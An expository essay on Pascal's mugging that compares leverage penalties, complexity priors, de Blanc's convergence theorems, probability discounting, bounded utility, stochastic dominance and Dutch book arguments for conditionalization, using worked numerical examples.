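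In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky argues that evidence can overcome even a prior of 10⁻⁶⁸. He supposes that the galaxies within reach could one day support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that this future depends on the 100 billion or so humans who have ever lived. Under a leverage penalty, the prior probability of being one of those humans is 10¹¹ divided by 10⁸⁰, times 10 because he lets each fate depend on up to ten decisions. The result is 10⁻⁶⁸, which takes about 226 bits of evidence to overcome. The eyes send the brain about a megabit per second even after some early processing, and Yudkowsky thinks a look around the room is enough to convince someone that she lives on Earth.

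Data count as evidence only where the rival hypotheses predict something different, so a megabit of data can provide less than a megabit of evidence. Yudkowsky acknowledges that his argument assumes the room is what it appears to be. If future civilizations ran 10²⁰ simulations of such a room for every real one, someone inside could not tell from what she saw whether her room was real or simulated.

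### The Muggle and the physicist

In the Harry Potter novels, Muggles are people who have no magic and often fail to notice it. Yudkowsky's Muggle uses a leverage penalty, so he gives a prior of 1 in a googolplex to the mugger's promise to save a googolplex lives. The mugger responds with the burning gap in the sky. His shabby clothes turn into black robes with tiny galaxies moving in them, and people in the next street scream, so they evidently see the gap too.

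The mugger offers to rearrange the planets and wait for the observatories to confirm it, or to let the listener examine the program that contains the googolplex people. The listener says neither would help, because he could easily take in 100 bits of evidence but needs something like a googol. He accepts that the man is a Matrix Lord, a being who runs this world as a computer simulation, but he cannot accept that this Matrix Lord will save a googolplex people by pressing the green button in front of him.

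A few days later, a colleague at the physics institute where the listener works brings him an explanation of dark energy. Her equations are very simple and fit petabytes of telescope data exactly. He studies them and says they must be false, because they imply that people alive now can affect a googolplex lives, and he has already given that a probability of 1 in a googolplex. If the equations were true, our descendants could use dark energy to run computers and create about a googolplex people, and we might prevent that by destroying ourselves.

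His reasoning is valid, given his prior. Let T be the colleague's theory, and let L be the claim that people now alive can affect a googolplex lives. L is at least as probable as T and L together, so:

credence in L ≥ credence in T × credence in L given T

If an outcome L has a credence of 1 in a googolplex, then a theory T that would make L as likely as not can have a credence of at most 2 in a googolplex. A tiny prior on an outcome therefore limits the credence of every theory that would make the outcome likely.

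The colleague looks for a gap in the argument by suggesting that her equations may be right but the effects of everything she does on the future cancel out to the googolth decimal place. The listener answers that only about 100 billion people have ever lived, so one person's share of the influence can hardly be less than one part in ten trillion. Dividing a googolplex by ten trillion only subtracts 13 from an exponent of 10¹⁰⁰. Ordinary doubts about whether anyone could build the computers would not help her either, because those doubts would have to be nearly as extreme as the prior itself.

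Disbelief is harder to defend in the physicist's case than in the alley. A man who asks for money may be a fraud, so refusing him seems prudent even when one cannot explain his tricks. The physicist's case gives no such reason for suspicion, because the evidence comes from telescopes and the colleague wants only to be believed. One reader of Yudkowsky's post asked why a theory of choice should be allowed to rule out physical theories.

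### A century of evidence

In a later exchange in the same post, another listener estimates the most evidence that could enter a human brain in a century. He puts the likelihood ratio at no more than 10^(10²⁶) to 1, "at the absurdly most". He assumes a megabit of sensory data per second, with at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of error in each bit. Those assumptions give a much lower figure:

- A century lasts about 3.16 × 10⁹ seconds, so the brain receives about 3.16 × 10¹⁵ bits of data.
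- A bit of data is most informative when the hypothesis predicts a 1 and its rival predicts a 0. If the rival is true, a 1 can then appear only by error, with a probability of 10⁻¹². The likelihood ratio is about 10¹² to 1, which is 40 bits of evidence from one bit of data.
- If the errors are independent, the ratios multiply: 10¹² to the power 3.16 × 10¹⁵ is about 10^(3.8 × 10¹⁶), or roughly 10^(4 × 10¹⁶).

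The listener's bound is correct but loose, since its exponent is more than two billion times too large. Both exponents are far smaller than that of a googolplex, which is 10¹⁰⁰. Someone who began at 1 in a googolplex and received perfect evidence for a century would end at odds of 1 to 10^(10¹⁰⁰ − 3.8 × 10¹⁶), and that exponent still rounds to 10¹⁰⁰ at eighty significant figures. Yudkowsky puts the number of atoms within range of our telescopes at 10⁸⁰. If each atom were an observer who lived for a century and shared all its evidence, the combined exponent would still be about 2,600 times too small to overcome that prior.

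On the same assumptions, nine bits of data would overcome a prior of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Nobody should accept anything so improbable after nine flashes of light, so the calculation greatly overestimates the strength of the evidence.

### Fakes and hallucinations

The calculation is too generous because it treats errors as independent. A fever, a drug or a hidden projector can make someone misperceive the whole scene at once. Yudkowsky's listener acknowledges this when he says that exotic possibilities would dominate well before he reached his bound. One of them is a Boltzmann brain, a mind with false experiences that forms by chance out of random matter.

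The likelihood ratio can never exceed 1 divided by the probability of having the same experience if the hypothesis is false. Suppose there is one chance in a billion that Pascal will hallucinate a burning sky or fall for a trick that looks like one. The sight can then provide at most 30 bits of evidence, however many megabits of visual data reach his brain.

More marvels may not add much evidence. If Pascal is already hallucinating, the chance that he will also see the mugger fly might be one in ten. Seeing the flight then multiplies his odds by at most about 10, from 1:10⁶ to 1:10⁵. The screams in the next street are weak evidence for the same reason, since he may be imagining them too.

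Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, calculated how quickly a shared cause of error limits what evidence can prove. In their example of a police identity parade, they drew on eyewitness experiments to assume that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They then allowed for a small chance that the police had run the parade badly, in which case each witness would pick the suspect 90% of the time whether or not he was guilty. They set the prior probability of guilt at 1/2.

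If one identity parade in a hundred is biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% probable. The whole procedure yields less than four bits of evidence. If only one parade in 10,000 is biased, the probability of guilt peaks at five witnesses, and ten unanimous witnesses are less convincing than three. In a fair parade, ten witnesses would all pick out a guilty man only about once in 700 times, so their agreement suggests that something went wrong. In cryptography, Gunn and colleagues found that some analyses had understated the error rate of important numerical tests by a factor of up to 2⁸⁰, which removes up to 80 bits of supposed evidence.

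Their model also shows how evidence can raise certainty above such a limit. If a test can still partly distinguish the hypotheses when something has gone wrong, certainty falls for a while and then rises again as results accumulate. Instead of making the fire bigger, the mugger would therefore do better to offer signs that would be hard for a fraud or a delusion to produce. Rearranging the planets, for example, would rule out a trick with a projector but not a delusion.

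Yudkowsky warns against taking this sort of doubt too far. Someone who accepts a prior of one in a million without question, but dismisses all the evidence against it as possible self-deception, can never change her mind. By the same reasoning, she should doubt that she lives on Earth. Yudkowsky thinks she should question the prior as hard as she questions the evidence.

The coin tosses suggest when the doubt is reasonable. A hallucination could have produced any of 10³⁰ sequences, so the woman with the coin has little reason to fear that it produced the one on her page. But a man who wants Pascal's wallet has good reason to fake a burning sky in particular, and Pascal might well hallucinate one after hearing the man's story. A prior of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ is therefore easy to overcome when it concerns a run of coin tosses, but probably not when it concerns the mugger's powers.

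## Keeping the size of the promise from deciding the matter

A burning sky raises Pascal's credence by a factor of a billion, but the mugger can raise the stakes far more just by adding an arrow to his number. Some proposals to remove this advantage make the credence fall as the promise grows, and others change only the rule for acting on the credence.

### Numbers that outgrow their descriptions

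A complexity penalty lowers the credence as the promise grows, but too slowly to offset that growth. Suppose an agent considers an endless list of hypotheses. The nth has probability 1/2ⁿ, and if it is true, her next act will save 2^(2ⁿ) lives.

| n | Probability | Lives | Probability × lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 256 | 32 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 65,536 | 4,096 |
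| 5 | 1/32 | 4,294,967,296 | 134,217,728 |

The probabilities add up to 1, but the last column has no finite sum. Arrow notation would make that column grow much faster.

The laws of probability only partly keep the size of the promise from deciding the matter. Probabilities can't total more than 1, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit, so the probability that the mugger will save exactly N people cannot stay above 1/N for every large N. It can still be far above 1/N for a few numbers. A complexity penalty gives 3↑↑↑↑3 much more credence than nearly all of its neighbours, because it has a short description and most numbers that large do not.

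As *Pascal's Muggle* points out, this problem arises even without a mugger. An agent who adds up every remote possibility must include those in which her slightest action affects 3↑↑4 people, and even less likely ones in which it affects 3↑↑5. Her sums then don't converge to a finite total, so she has no expected utility for paying the mugger, refusing him, or doing anything else.

The mathematician Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved a general version of this. His agent feeds a number into an unknown machine and cares about the number that comes out. He assumes that:

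- the agent has tried finitely many inputs and considers every computable rule that fits the results (a rule is computable if some program can carry it out);
- each of these rules gets a positive probability, and some computable function sets a floor under the probabilities;
- the agent's utility has no limit, and its absolute value stays at or above some computable function that also has no limit.

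It follows that the expected utility of any untried input does not converge. In the proof, de Blanc lists all possible programs and lets B(n) be the largest output that any of the first n gives for that input, ignoring programs that never finish. B is not computable, and it exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each program that sets a new largest output, he constructs a rule that fits all the agent's past results and then produces an output worth at least B(n) in absolute value. The lower bound on the probabilities is computable, so its reciprocal is too, and B exceeds that reciprocal infinitely often. Each time, the rule's probability multiplied by its utility is at least 1 in absolute value, and a sum with infinitely many such terms cannot converge. If such an agent's utility function is computable, its expected utilities converge only if the function is bounded.

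De Blanc's sequel, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), extended the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. More evidence doesn't help this agent, because the troublesome hypotheses predict with certainty everything it has seen so far, so conditionalization never lowers their probability. De Blanc acknowledges that one of his assumptions is doubtful, namely that the agent's utility depends only on its own perceptions, as if a person cared about seeing her family well and not about her family. Possible remedies include dropping that assumption, using an uncomputable utility function or excluding some computable environments, but he suggests that the simplest may be to bound the utility function.

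### Hanson's leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested changing the prior instead. If one person alone decides the fate of N others, only one of those N + 1 people has that power. Someone who does not yet know which of them she is should therefore assign a probability of about 1/N to being that person.

Yudkowsky's version allows for shared responsibility. Suppose that a life has at most ten turning points, and that at most ten people's decisions settle each one. Then at most 100 people can have a decisive say in anyone's fate. In a world of M people, there are at most 100M links between people who decide and people whose fates they decide. Anyone who decides X fates has X of those links, so at most 100M/X people can do so. They make up at most 100/X of the population, whatever its size.

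This argument relies on counting other people, but Bostrom's mugger promises extra days to Pascal himself. Yudkowsky suggests counting points in a network of causes instead of people. Only a small fraction of all the days anyone ever lives can have 10¹⁸ other days depending on them. To use this version, Pascal would have to treat today as a random draw from all days of life, which is more contentious than treating himself as a random person.

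The penalty cancels the size of the promise. Ignoring the factor of 100, the prior odds that the mugger will save N people are 1 to N, so before any evidence the offer is worth N × 1/N, or about one life. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of L changes the odds to L to N, and the expected number of lives becomes:

N × L ÷ (N + L)

When N is much larger than L, this is almost exactly L. For the burning sky, L is a billion, which gives the following results.

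| Lives promised | Credence after the gap in the sky | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 99.9% | about 1 million |
| 1 billion | 1/2 | 500 million |
| 10¹² | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 billion |
| 10¹⁸ | about 1 in a billion | about 1 billion |
| 3↑↑↑3 | 10⁹/3↑↑↑3 | about 1 billion |

Once the promise is large enough, the mugger can improve his offer only with better evidence. Yudkowsky's victim hands over five dollars while insisting that the mugger is almost certainly lying. Yudkowsky finds this reasoning suspiciously clever, but less stupid than ignoring the sky, as the Muggle does.

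A leverage penalty is not enough by itself. Even with the penalty, and before the sky opens, five dollars buys one expected life, which is a very low price. The victim can also negotiate a lower one. If the mugger agrees to save 3↑↑↑3/500 people for a penny, the prior rises to 500/3↑↑↑3, and the penny buys one expected life too. And if each possible promise, N, N + 1, N + 2 and so on, contributes one expected life, the total is infinite.

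Yudkowsky therefore combines the two penalties. Suppose the mugger's story takes 50 bits to describe. The offer is then worth about 10⁻¹⁵ of a life before the gap opens. Afterwards it is worth about a millionth of a life instead of a billion lives, so the victim would be paying about $5.6 million per life. Each hypothesis now contributes no more than its complexity penalty allows, and those contributions have a finite sum. De Blanc's theorem does not apply, because a prior with both penalties cannot have a computable floor.

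*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects to letting the credence fall even faster than the promise grows, because an agent with such a steep prior might accept 2,000 small promises for a penny each but refuse the same total benefit for twenty dollars. The haggling shows that a prior that falls in exact proportion also has this problem, though it is supposed to avoid it. Each penny offer is worth one expected life, the same as the twenty-dollar offer. Either agent would do better to notice that the 2,000 promises come from one man and all depend on whether he has the powers.

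### Dust specks, copies and endless worlds

Hanson's reasoning is about decisive power over people's lives. Suppose the mugger only promises to keep a speck of dust out of the eye of each of 3↑↑↑3 people. For anyone who adds up small harms, that many specks are still worse than a death. But any number of people can have small effects on a life, so the limit of 100 no longer applies, and without it the penalty has no basis.

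A defender can answer by counting amounts of benefit instead of fates. Suppose everything good or bad in a life adds up to at most K specks' worth, and at most ten people control each speck. Then at most 10K people can have a speck's worth of control over any one life, and the share of people who can spare X others a speck each is at most 10K/X. The expected benefit is therefore at most 10K specks, the equivalent of ten whole lives, however large X is. This reply works only if there is a limit to how good or bad a single life can be. Bostrom's mugger, who offers one man as many days as he likes, would deny that there is.

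*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* adds that a 1/N prior makes it absurdly unlikely that humanity can do anything about global warming, since a solution might affect trillions of future people. That prior is low, but ordinary observation can overcome it, as it could overcome Yudkowsky's prior of 10⁻⁶⁸.

Infinite populations cause more trouble for Hanson's counting argument. We can divide infinitely many people into groups of a million and let the first person decide the fates of the first group, the second person those of the second group, and so on. Everyone then decides a million fates, and no one's fate is decided twice, so counting gives no reason to expect such power to be rare. Yudkowsky replies that if a problem arises only with infinity, infinity may be the source of the problem.

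Alex Mennen, a critic of the leverage penalty, argues in *More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior* that ever larger finite populations cause the same trouble. There might be N copies of the victim, where N is 3↑↑↑3, and a Matrix Lord who will approach one of them and kill the others if she refuses to pay. If the victim is choosing a policy for all her copies, this possibility favours paying. Readers replied that a world with N copies and only ordinary fraudsters is much more likely. In that world, a policy of paying would cost a vast number of copies five dollars each, which favours refusing. Mennen accepted this but then proposed a world with N² copies, in which N of them meet real Matrix Lords and each Lord controls N others. That favours paying again, but considering a world of N² copies with no Matrix Lords switches the answer to refusing, and adding a world of N³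 copies with many Lords switches it back. Mennen compares the result to the sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which has no value, although stopping at different points gives 0 or 1.

The dispute depends partly on how observers should reason about their own existence. Suppose there is a 1/2 chance that the world contains one person and a 1/2 chance that it contains two. On the self-sampling assumption, an observer's existence gives her no reason to favour either world. On the self-indication assumption, the second world is twice as likely because it contains twice as many observers. Mennen says that self-sampling can produce a leverage penalty of about 1/N. But suppose everyone in either world may bet on which world it is, and utility simply adds up across people. A bet on the second world wins twice if it is right, because two people place it, so the best policy is to bet at odds of up to 2 to 1. Those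 odds match the self-indication assumption. If the expected number of people is infinite, however, self-indication gives no definite probability that the mugger is honest.

Yudkowsky's combined prior in effect gives each universe a fixed weight based on its simplicity and divides that weight among everything in it, so each person's share shrinks as the number of people grows. A victim who thinks her own share is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of the total cannot believe that anyone controls lives with more than 10¹⁰⁰ times her weight. Mennen agrees that this would make the sums converge, but sees no strong reason to think such weights exist. If they don't, it is hard to say why an experience in one place should matter less than the same experience in another.

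### Choosing a prior for its results

Yudkowsky's account leaves him open to the accusation that he worked backwards from the decision. When the mugger asks whether he really puts the odds at 1 in 3↑↑↑3, he says that this probably has to follow from his refusal to pay. He adds that his sums would not converge otherwise. Some readers objected that a probability should reflect the world, and that a sum's failure to converge is no reason to change it.

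We can test the accusation that the penalty is only an excuse for not paying by considering a passer-by who overhears the offer but isn't asked for money. If the accusation were right, she should be free to believe the mugger. But if few people ever have this sort of power, few ever stand beside someone who does. Hanson's reasoning therefore gives her nearly the same reason to doubt the mugger as the victim has, so the penalty passes this test.

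The penalty does worse in a test that Mennen proposes. After the sky has opened, the mugger adds that if he is telling the truth about the 3↑↑↑3 lives, some unlikely event will also happen. The victim later gets a chance to bet on that event at good odds. Most people would think this tip worth a small bet. Someone with a credence of 10⁹/3↑↑↑3 in the mugger's honesty would give it no weight. Mennen concludes that people do not have the credences that the penalty prescribes, and that they refuse to pay the mugger because their utility is bounded.

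This is good evidence about what people believe, but Hanson's argument is about what they ought to believe. Unlike the desire to make a sum converge, counting positions of power gives a reason for a low prior, whether or not anyone wants to keep five dollars.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, has a different defence of sceptical priors, which is that they come from experience. Someone who has looked at many projects knows roughly how much good projects do and how often impressive estimates turn out to be wrong. In a simple model, she expects a project's value to follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. She then hears an estimate of X from a source whose typical error is as large as X itself. Weighting the prior and the estimate by their precision gives:

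adjusted estimate = X ÷ (X² + 1)

An estimate of 10 shrinks to about 0.1, and an estimate of 1,000 to about 0.001, so a larger claim with no better support counts for less. Karnofsky denies that this rules out enormous benefits in advance. Strong arguments for a project's impact may overcome the prior, but the size of the possible benefit alone cannot.

This answers the accusation for ordinary charities, because experience supplies the prior. Experience is a much weaker guide to the far end of the curve. Nobody has observed enough projects to distinguish a bell curve from one that looks similar in the middle but falls much more slowly at the extremes. Under a bell curve, a value 20 standard deviations above average has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁹, and larger values soon become as hard to believe as anything the Muggle rejects. Under some curves that fall more slowly, the expected value is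 infinite. The mugger's offer lies at the far end, where the choice between these curves matters and we lack the experience to make it.

### Ignoring what is too unlikely

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed treating very improbable cases as if their probability were zero. He was trying to explain why nobody would pay a fortune to play the St Petersburg game. In this game, a coin is tossed until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every toss, which makes the expected prize infinite. The philosopher Bradley Monton revived the idea in 2019 under the name "Nicolausian discounting". An agent ignores outcomes whose probability falls below a discounting threshold, then maximizes expected utility as usual. If Pascal's threshold is 10⁻¹⁰, he can refuse the mugger without pretending that his credence is lower than it is.

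Any particular threshold is hard to justify. In the eighteenth century, the Comte de Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000 because that was roughly the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man would die within a day, a risk such men ignore. Monton lets individuals choose their own threshold, within reason.

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* shows how to exploit someone who ignores probabilities at or below some threshold. Suppose a man's threshold is 1/20, and a friend proposes rolling a twenty-sided die. On 1 to 19 the man wins a penny, and on 20 he loses everything he owns. He ignores the chance of a 20 and agrees to play. If he agrees every time, he has a 64% chance of ruin within twenty rolls. The same scheme works against a smaller threshold if the die has more sides.

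He could protect himself by treating the rolls as a single decision. Even two rolls give a 9.75% chance of ruin, which is above his threshold. But he would then need to know how many rolls he will ever face, and how many other small risks to group with them. People who drive to work every day have the same problem.

Which outcomes fall below the threshold also depends on how finely one divides them. After the sky opens, Pascal has a credence of 10⁻⁷ that the mugger will deliver, well above a threshold of 10⁻¹⁰. Suppose the happy days could begin at any minute of the coming week. A week has 10,080 minutes, so each version has a probability of about 10⁻¹¹, and Pascal could ignore each of them. If he described every outcome in this much detail, he might have none left to consider.

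Separating outcomes only when Pascal values them differently would deal with the minute, which he doesn't care about. But it wouldn't help if the mugger promised 10¹⁸ days plus a random number of days between 1 and 10,000, because Pascal cares slightly about each extra day. A better rule is tail discounting, in which he ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends, where the total probability is below the threshold. The 10,000 versions then count together, and their total probability of 10⁻⁷ is large enough to matter.

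### Before the sky opens and after

An agent with a threshold must also decide which credences to apply it to. If Pascal applies it to his prior and lowers his credence from 10⁻¹⁶ to 0, no display can change his mind. A sensible discounter therefore keeps his credences as they are and ignores small ones only when making a decision. But he may make that decision before or after he sees the evidence.

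Suppose Pascal knows in the morning that he will meet the mugger, who will offer him 10¹⁸ days for his wallet. Suppose also that a genuine Operator would certainly open the sky, while anyone else would appear to do so once in a billion times. Pascal considers a plan to pay only if the sky opens.

| | Chance of losing the wallet | Chance of getting the days | Choice with a threshold of 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
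| In the morning | about 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁶ | refuse |
| After the sky opens | 1 | 10⁻⁷ | pay |

In the morning, the probability of the plan's cost is above the threshold and the probability of its benefit is below it, so the plan looks like a pure loss. After the sky opens, both count, and paying has an expected value of 10¹¹ utils. Pascal has not misread the evidence, and he has learned nothing he did not plan for. Without the threshold, he would favour paying at both times.

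The philosopher Petra Kosonen argues that this sort of inconsistency over time leaves discounters open to exploitation. In the morning, Pascal would pay a tiny fee to lock his wallet so that he couldn't hand it over. If the sky then opened, he would pay a second fee to unlock it. If the sky stayed shut, he would have paid for a lock he didn't need. Either way, he would be worse off than if he had never bought the lock.

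He could avoid this by sticking to the morning's plan, but then he would refuse the mugger under a burning sky even though his credence is above his own threshold. Or he could foresee that he will unlock the wallet, and so never lock it. That would save the fees, but he would then expect to do something he now considers a mistake. Kosonen concludes that the threat of exploitation undermines the case for discounting.

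### How far to follow the odds

The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that the alternatives have problems of their own. In their example, a dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. He may swap it for a ticket that gives a 99.9% chance of ten years, then swap that for one with 99.9% of the previous chance and ten times the years, and so on. Each swap looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them he has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years and a chance of about 2 in 10²² of using it.

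Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of such choices must be reckless, timid or intransitive. Under a reckless theory, he should give up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of something enormous. Under a timid theory, he may pass up an arbitrarily large improvement to avoid a tiny extra risk. Under an intransitive theory, every swap is acceptable, but the last ticket still ranks below the first.

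A threshold is timid at one point. With a threshold of 10⁻¹⁰, the man accepts 23,014 swaps and refuses the next because it would bring his chance just below the threshold. By then he has traded a guaranteed year for a chance of about one in ten billion, so the threshold has not protected him from a fairly wild gamble. A leverage penalty would not help either, because the example stipulates the probabilities. Someone who relies on the penalty has to say that no one could be justified in believing those probabilities for such huge rewards.

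Bounded utility is also timid, but it limits the effect of a prize's size gradually. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarizes the game theorist Robert Aumann's argument for bounding utility. If utility had no limit, then for any probability, however small, some prize would be so good that a person should give up a long and happy life for that chance of winning it.

Suppose nothing could be worth more to Pascal than 10¹⁰ wallets. He then refuses any offer with less than a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of success, however many days the mugger adds. He refuses when the chance is 10⁻¹⁶, but pays when it is 10⁻⁷ if the value of the promised days is close to his limit. In the morning, the plan to pay if the sky opens has an expected benefit of about 10⁻⁶ utils and a cost of 10⁻⁹, so he approves of it then too. Like the threshold, the limit leads him to refuse very improbable offers, but it also keeps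 his morning plan consistent with his later choice.

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes an immortal being whose utility reaches its limit and who, with nothing left to gain, stops moving and starves. That would happen only if utility reached the limit. It can instead keep rising towards the limit forever, so that another happy day is always worth something. The more serious problem is that, if the value of saving lives has a limit, someone who learns that the universe already contains a vast number of happy people should care less about saving one more, even though that number makes no difference to the person in danger.

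Another approach, proposed by Tarsney (2019) in *Exceeding Expectations*, replaces the requirement to maximize expected utility with stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. The rule only forbids choosing a dominated option. Taken alone, a bet that wins 3 utils on heads and loses 1 on tails does not dominate declining, because declining gives a better chance of avoiding a loss.

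On Tarsney's view, an agent who cares about the total value in the world is already very uncertain what that total will be. Suppose the probability she assigns to each total falls exponentially on both sides of 0, by a factor of about 2.7 for every 10 utils. If she declines the bet, she has a 6.8% chance of a total below −20. If she accepts, that chance drops to 6.2%, and her chance of ending up below any other given total drops too. With this uncertainty, accepting dominates declining, so she must take the bet.

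The same model applies to Pascal's offer, with b replacing 10 as the measure of his uncertainty. When the promise is much larger than b, paying dominates refusing only if b is at least about 1 divided by the chance that the mugger delivers. This threshold is about 10¹⁶ utils before the sky opens and 10⁷ afterwards. Adding arrows to the promise does not change either figure. If Pascal's uncertainty is below the threshold, he may either pay or refuse, which fits Tarsney's view that long shots of this kind are optional and not irrational.

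The protection depends heavily on how uncertain he is. A total of 10¹⁶ happy days is about 3,400 years of life for eight billion people, and anyone who wonders how long humanity will survive could easily be more uncertain than that. In this model, such a person would have to pay the mugger before seeing any evidence. If the uncertainty instead followed a bell curve, whose ends fall away faster than exponentially, paying would never dominate refusing, however wide the curve.

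## Arguments for never changing the prior

Pascal may hope to refuse the mugger now and revise his prior if the sky opens. The mugger argues that Pascal cannot plan to do both, because if he knows what he would believe after seeing the sky open, he should already be partly persuaded. There are also more general arguments for keeping one's prior. Some are meant to show only that an agent's present plans must fit her present prior. Others are meant to show that she must keep a prior she adopted in the past, which is much harder to justify.

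### Evidence that Pascal only imagines

In *Pascal's Muggle*, a mugger and his listener imagine the sky opening, after which the listener hands over five dollars and asks why his prior was wrong. The mugger thinks this imagined scene proves his case. He argues that if evidence with a likelihood ratio of at most 10^(10²⁶) to 1 would persuade the listener, the listener's credence must already be at least about 1 in 10^(10²⁶), which is more than enough to justify paying when 3↑↑↑3 lives are at stake. The mugger calls this "the method of imaginary updates".

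Smaller numbers make the argument easier to check. Let H be the claim that the mugger will save 10⁴⁰ lives if Pascal pays him, and let E be some astonishing sign. The inequality that the Muggle used against his colleague's equations applies here too:

credence in H ≥ credence in E × credence in H given E

The mugger uses it to push a credence up instead of down. Suppose Pascal gives the sign a credence of 10⁻³⁰ and admits that, if he saw it, he would think the mugger as likely as not to deliver. His credence in H must then be at least 5 × 10⁻³¹, which makes the offer worth at least five billion lives. If he instead says his credence in H is only 10⁻⁴⁵, the offer is worth a hundred-thousandth of a life, but his credence in H given the sign can be no higher than 10⁻¹⁵, which contradicts the one half he admitted.

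The inequality is a theorem, so Pascal can only question the numbers put into it. When he says "I would believe it," he may only be predicting his state of mind. He could equally predict that he would believe the mugger after a blow to the head, and nobody would take that as evidence of what he thinks now. The prediction matches his conditional credence only if he expects to respond to the sign by conditionalizing. Yudkowsky, who refuses to pay, expects to revise his prior instead of conditionalizing. He excuses the incoherence by arguing that no real reasoner has unlimited computing power.

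The figure of 10⁻³⁰ is also suspicious. If seeing the sign would raise Pascal's credence that the mugger will deliver to one half, his prior credence in seeing the sign *without* the mugger delivering must be 5 × 10⁻³¹, and that has to include every possible fraud and hallucination. Suppose the mugger writes down a sequence of 100 coin tosses in advance and gets them all right. The probability of doing this by luck is about 8 in 10³¹, but a conjuror switching the paper is far more likely. If Pascal puts the chance of such a trick at one in a billion, a prior of 5 × 10⁻³¹ that the mugger will give the sign and then deliver leaves him with a credence of at most about 5 × 10⁻²² after the sign. To reach one half, that prior would have to be about one in a billion.

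Pascal can therefore reverse the argument. If he is sure that his credence in H is tiny, he can conclude that the sign should not persuade him, whatever he first said. The mugger's argument is still good against most people, because they are much surer of what they would think under a burning sky than of whether their credence is 10⁻³¹ or 10⁻⁴⁵.

### Paying now or waiting

If Pascal accepts all the mugger's numbers, the five billion lives come entirely from the possibility that the sign appears, so he could wait for the sign.

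| Plan | Expected lives saved | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pay now | 5 billion, plus 10⁴⁰ × the credence that the mugger would deliver without giving the sign | $5 |
| Pay only if the sign appears | 5 billion | $5 × 10⁻³⁰ |

If the mugger will still take the money after the sign, waiting for the sign secures everything that the imagined evidence guarantees and loses almost nothing. To justify paying now, the mugger needs a further premise about what happens if no sign comes.

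Such a premise is easy to find. Suppose Pascal could otherwise use his five dollars to save a thousandth of a life. Paying now then beats the plan in the bottom row if his credence that the mugger would deliver without giving the sign is above 10⁻⁴³. He already has a credence of 5 × 10⁻³¹ that the mugger would deliver *with* the sign, so he needs only to think that one honest Matrix Lord in five trillion would deliver without giving it. To deny this, he would have to be extraordinarily confident that an honest Matrix Lord would give the sign.

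But Pascal has a better plan than either row of the table. He can wait to see whether the sign appears and then decide. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that looking at free evidence before making a decision never lowers its expected utility, if the agent conditionalizes and then chooses what looks best. If no sign appears, Pascal has to consider Matrix Lords who give none, and the evidence he imagined no longer sets a lower limit on his credence. The mugger would have to argue for that credence directly, as he did at the start.

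Imagined evidence therefore supports paying at once only if Pascal would lose something by waiting, for example because the offer is about to expire. A mugger can easily set a deadline, but Pascal should then ask why a man who can open the sky wants the money before doing so. The answer will probably lower Pascal's credence.

### A book of bets

The argument from imagined evidence works only against someone who should conditionalize. David Lewis devised the best-known argument that everyone should, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. It is a diachronic Dutch book, a series of bets made at different times, each of which an agent considers fair but which together guarantee her a loss.

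Suppose a woman has lent money to a stranger. Her credence that he will show her an identity card is 0.2, and her credence that he will repay her, given that he shows it, is 0.5. But she plans to raise her credence in repayment to 0.6 if she sees the card. A bookmaker who knows her plan offers three bets, whose stakes come from Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*:

1. She pays 2 cents for a ticket worth 10 cents if the stranger shows the card.
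2. She receives 50 cents and promises to pay $1 if he repays. If he does not show the card, this bet is off and she returns the 50 cents.
3. If he shows the card, she then pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if he repays.

| | No card | Card, repays | Card, does not repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | −2¢ | +8¢ | +8¢ |
| Bet 2 | 0 | −50¢ | +50¢ |
| Bet 3 | not offered | +40¢ | −60¢ |
| Total | −2¢ | −2¢ | −2¢ |

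Each price matches her credence at the time, yet she loses 2 cents whatever happens. The bookmaker would reverse the bets if she planned to lower her credence instead. If she planned to conditionalize, no series of bets at prices matching her credences would guarantee her a loss.

The argument assumes that she will take any bet at a price that matches her credence, and that the values of her bets simply add up. Her loss equals the size of the planned departure multiplied by her credence in the evidence, which here is 0.1 × 0.2 of a dollar, or two cents. The loss is far smaller for signs like the mugger's. If Pascal gives a sign a credence of 10⁻³⁰ and plans to raise his credence in the mugger's claim to one half on seeing it, when his conditional credence is nearly zero, a bookmaker with one-dollar stakes can be sure of winning about 5 × 10⁻³¹ of a dollar. That sum is too small to justify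 changing one's standards of reasoning. Defenders of the argument usually reply that the money only makes an inconsistency visible. The woman sells a bet on repayment for 50 cents while planning to buy back the same bet, in the same circumstances, for 60.

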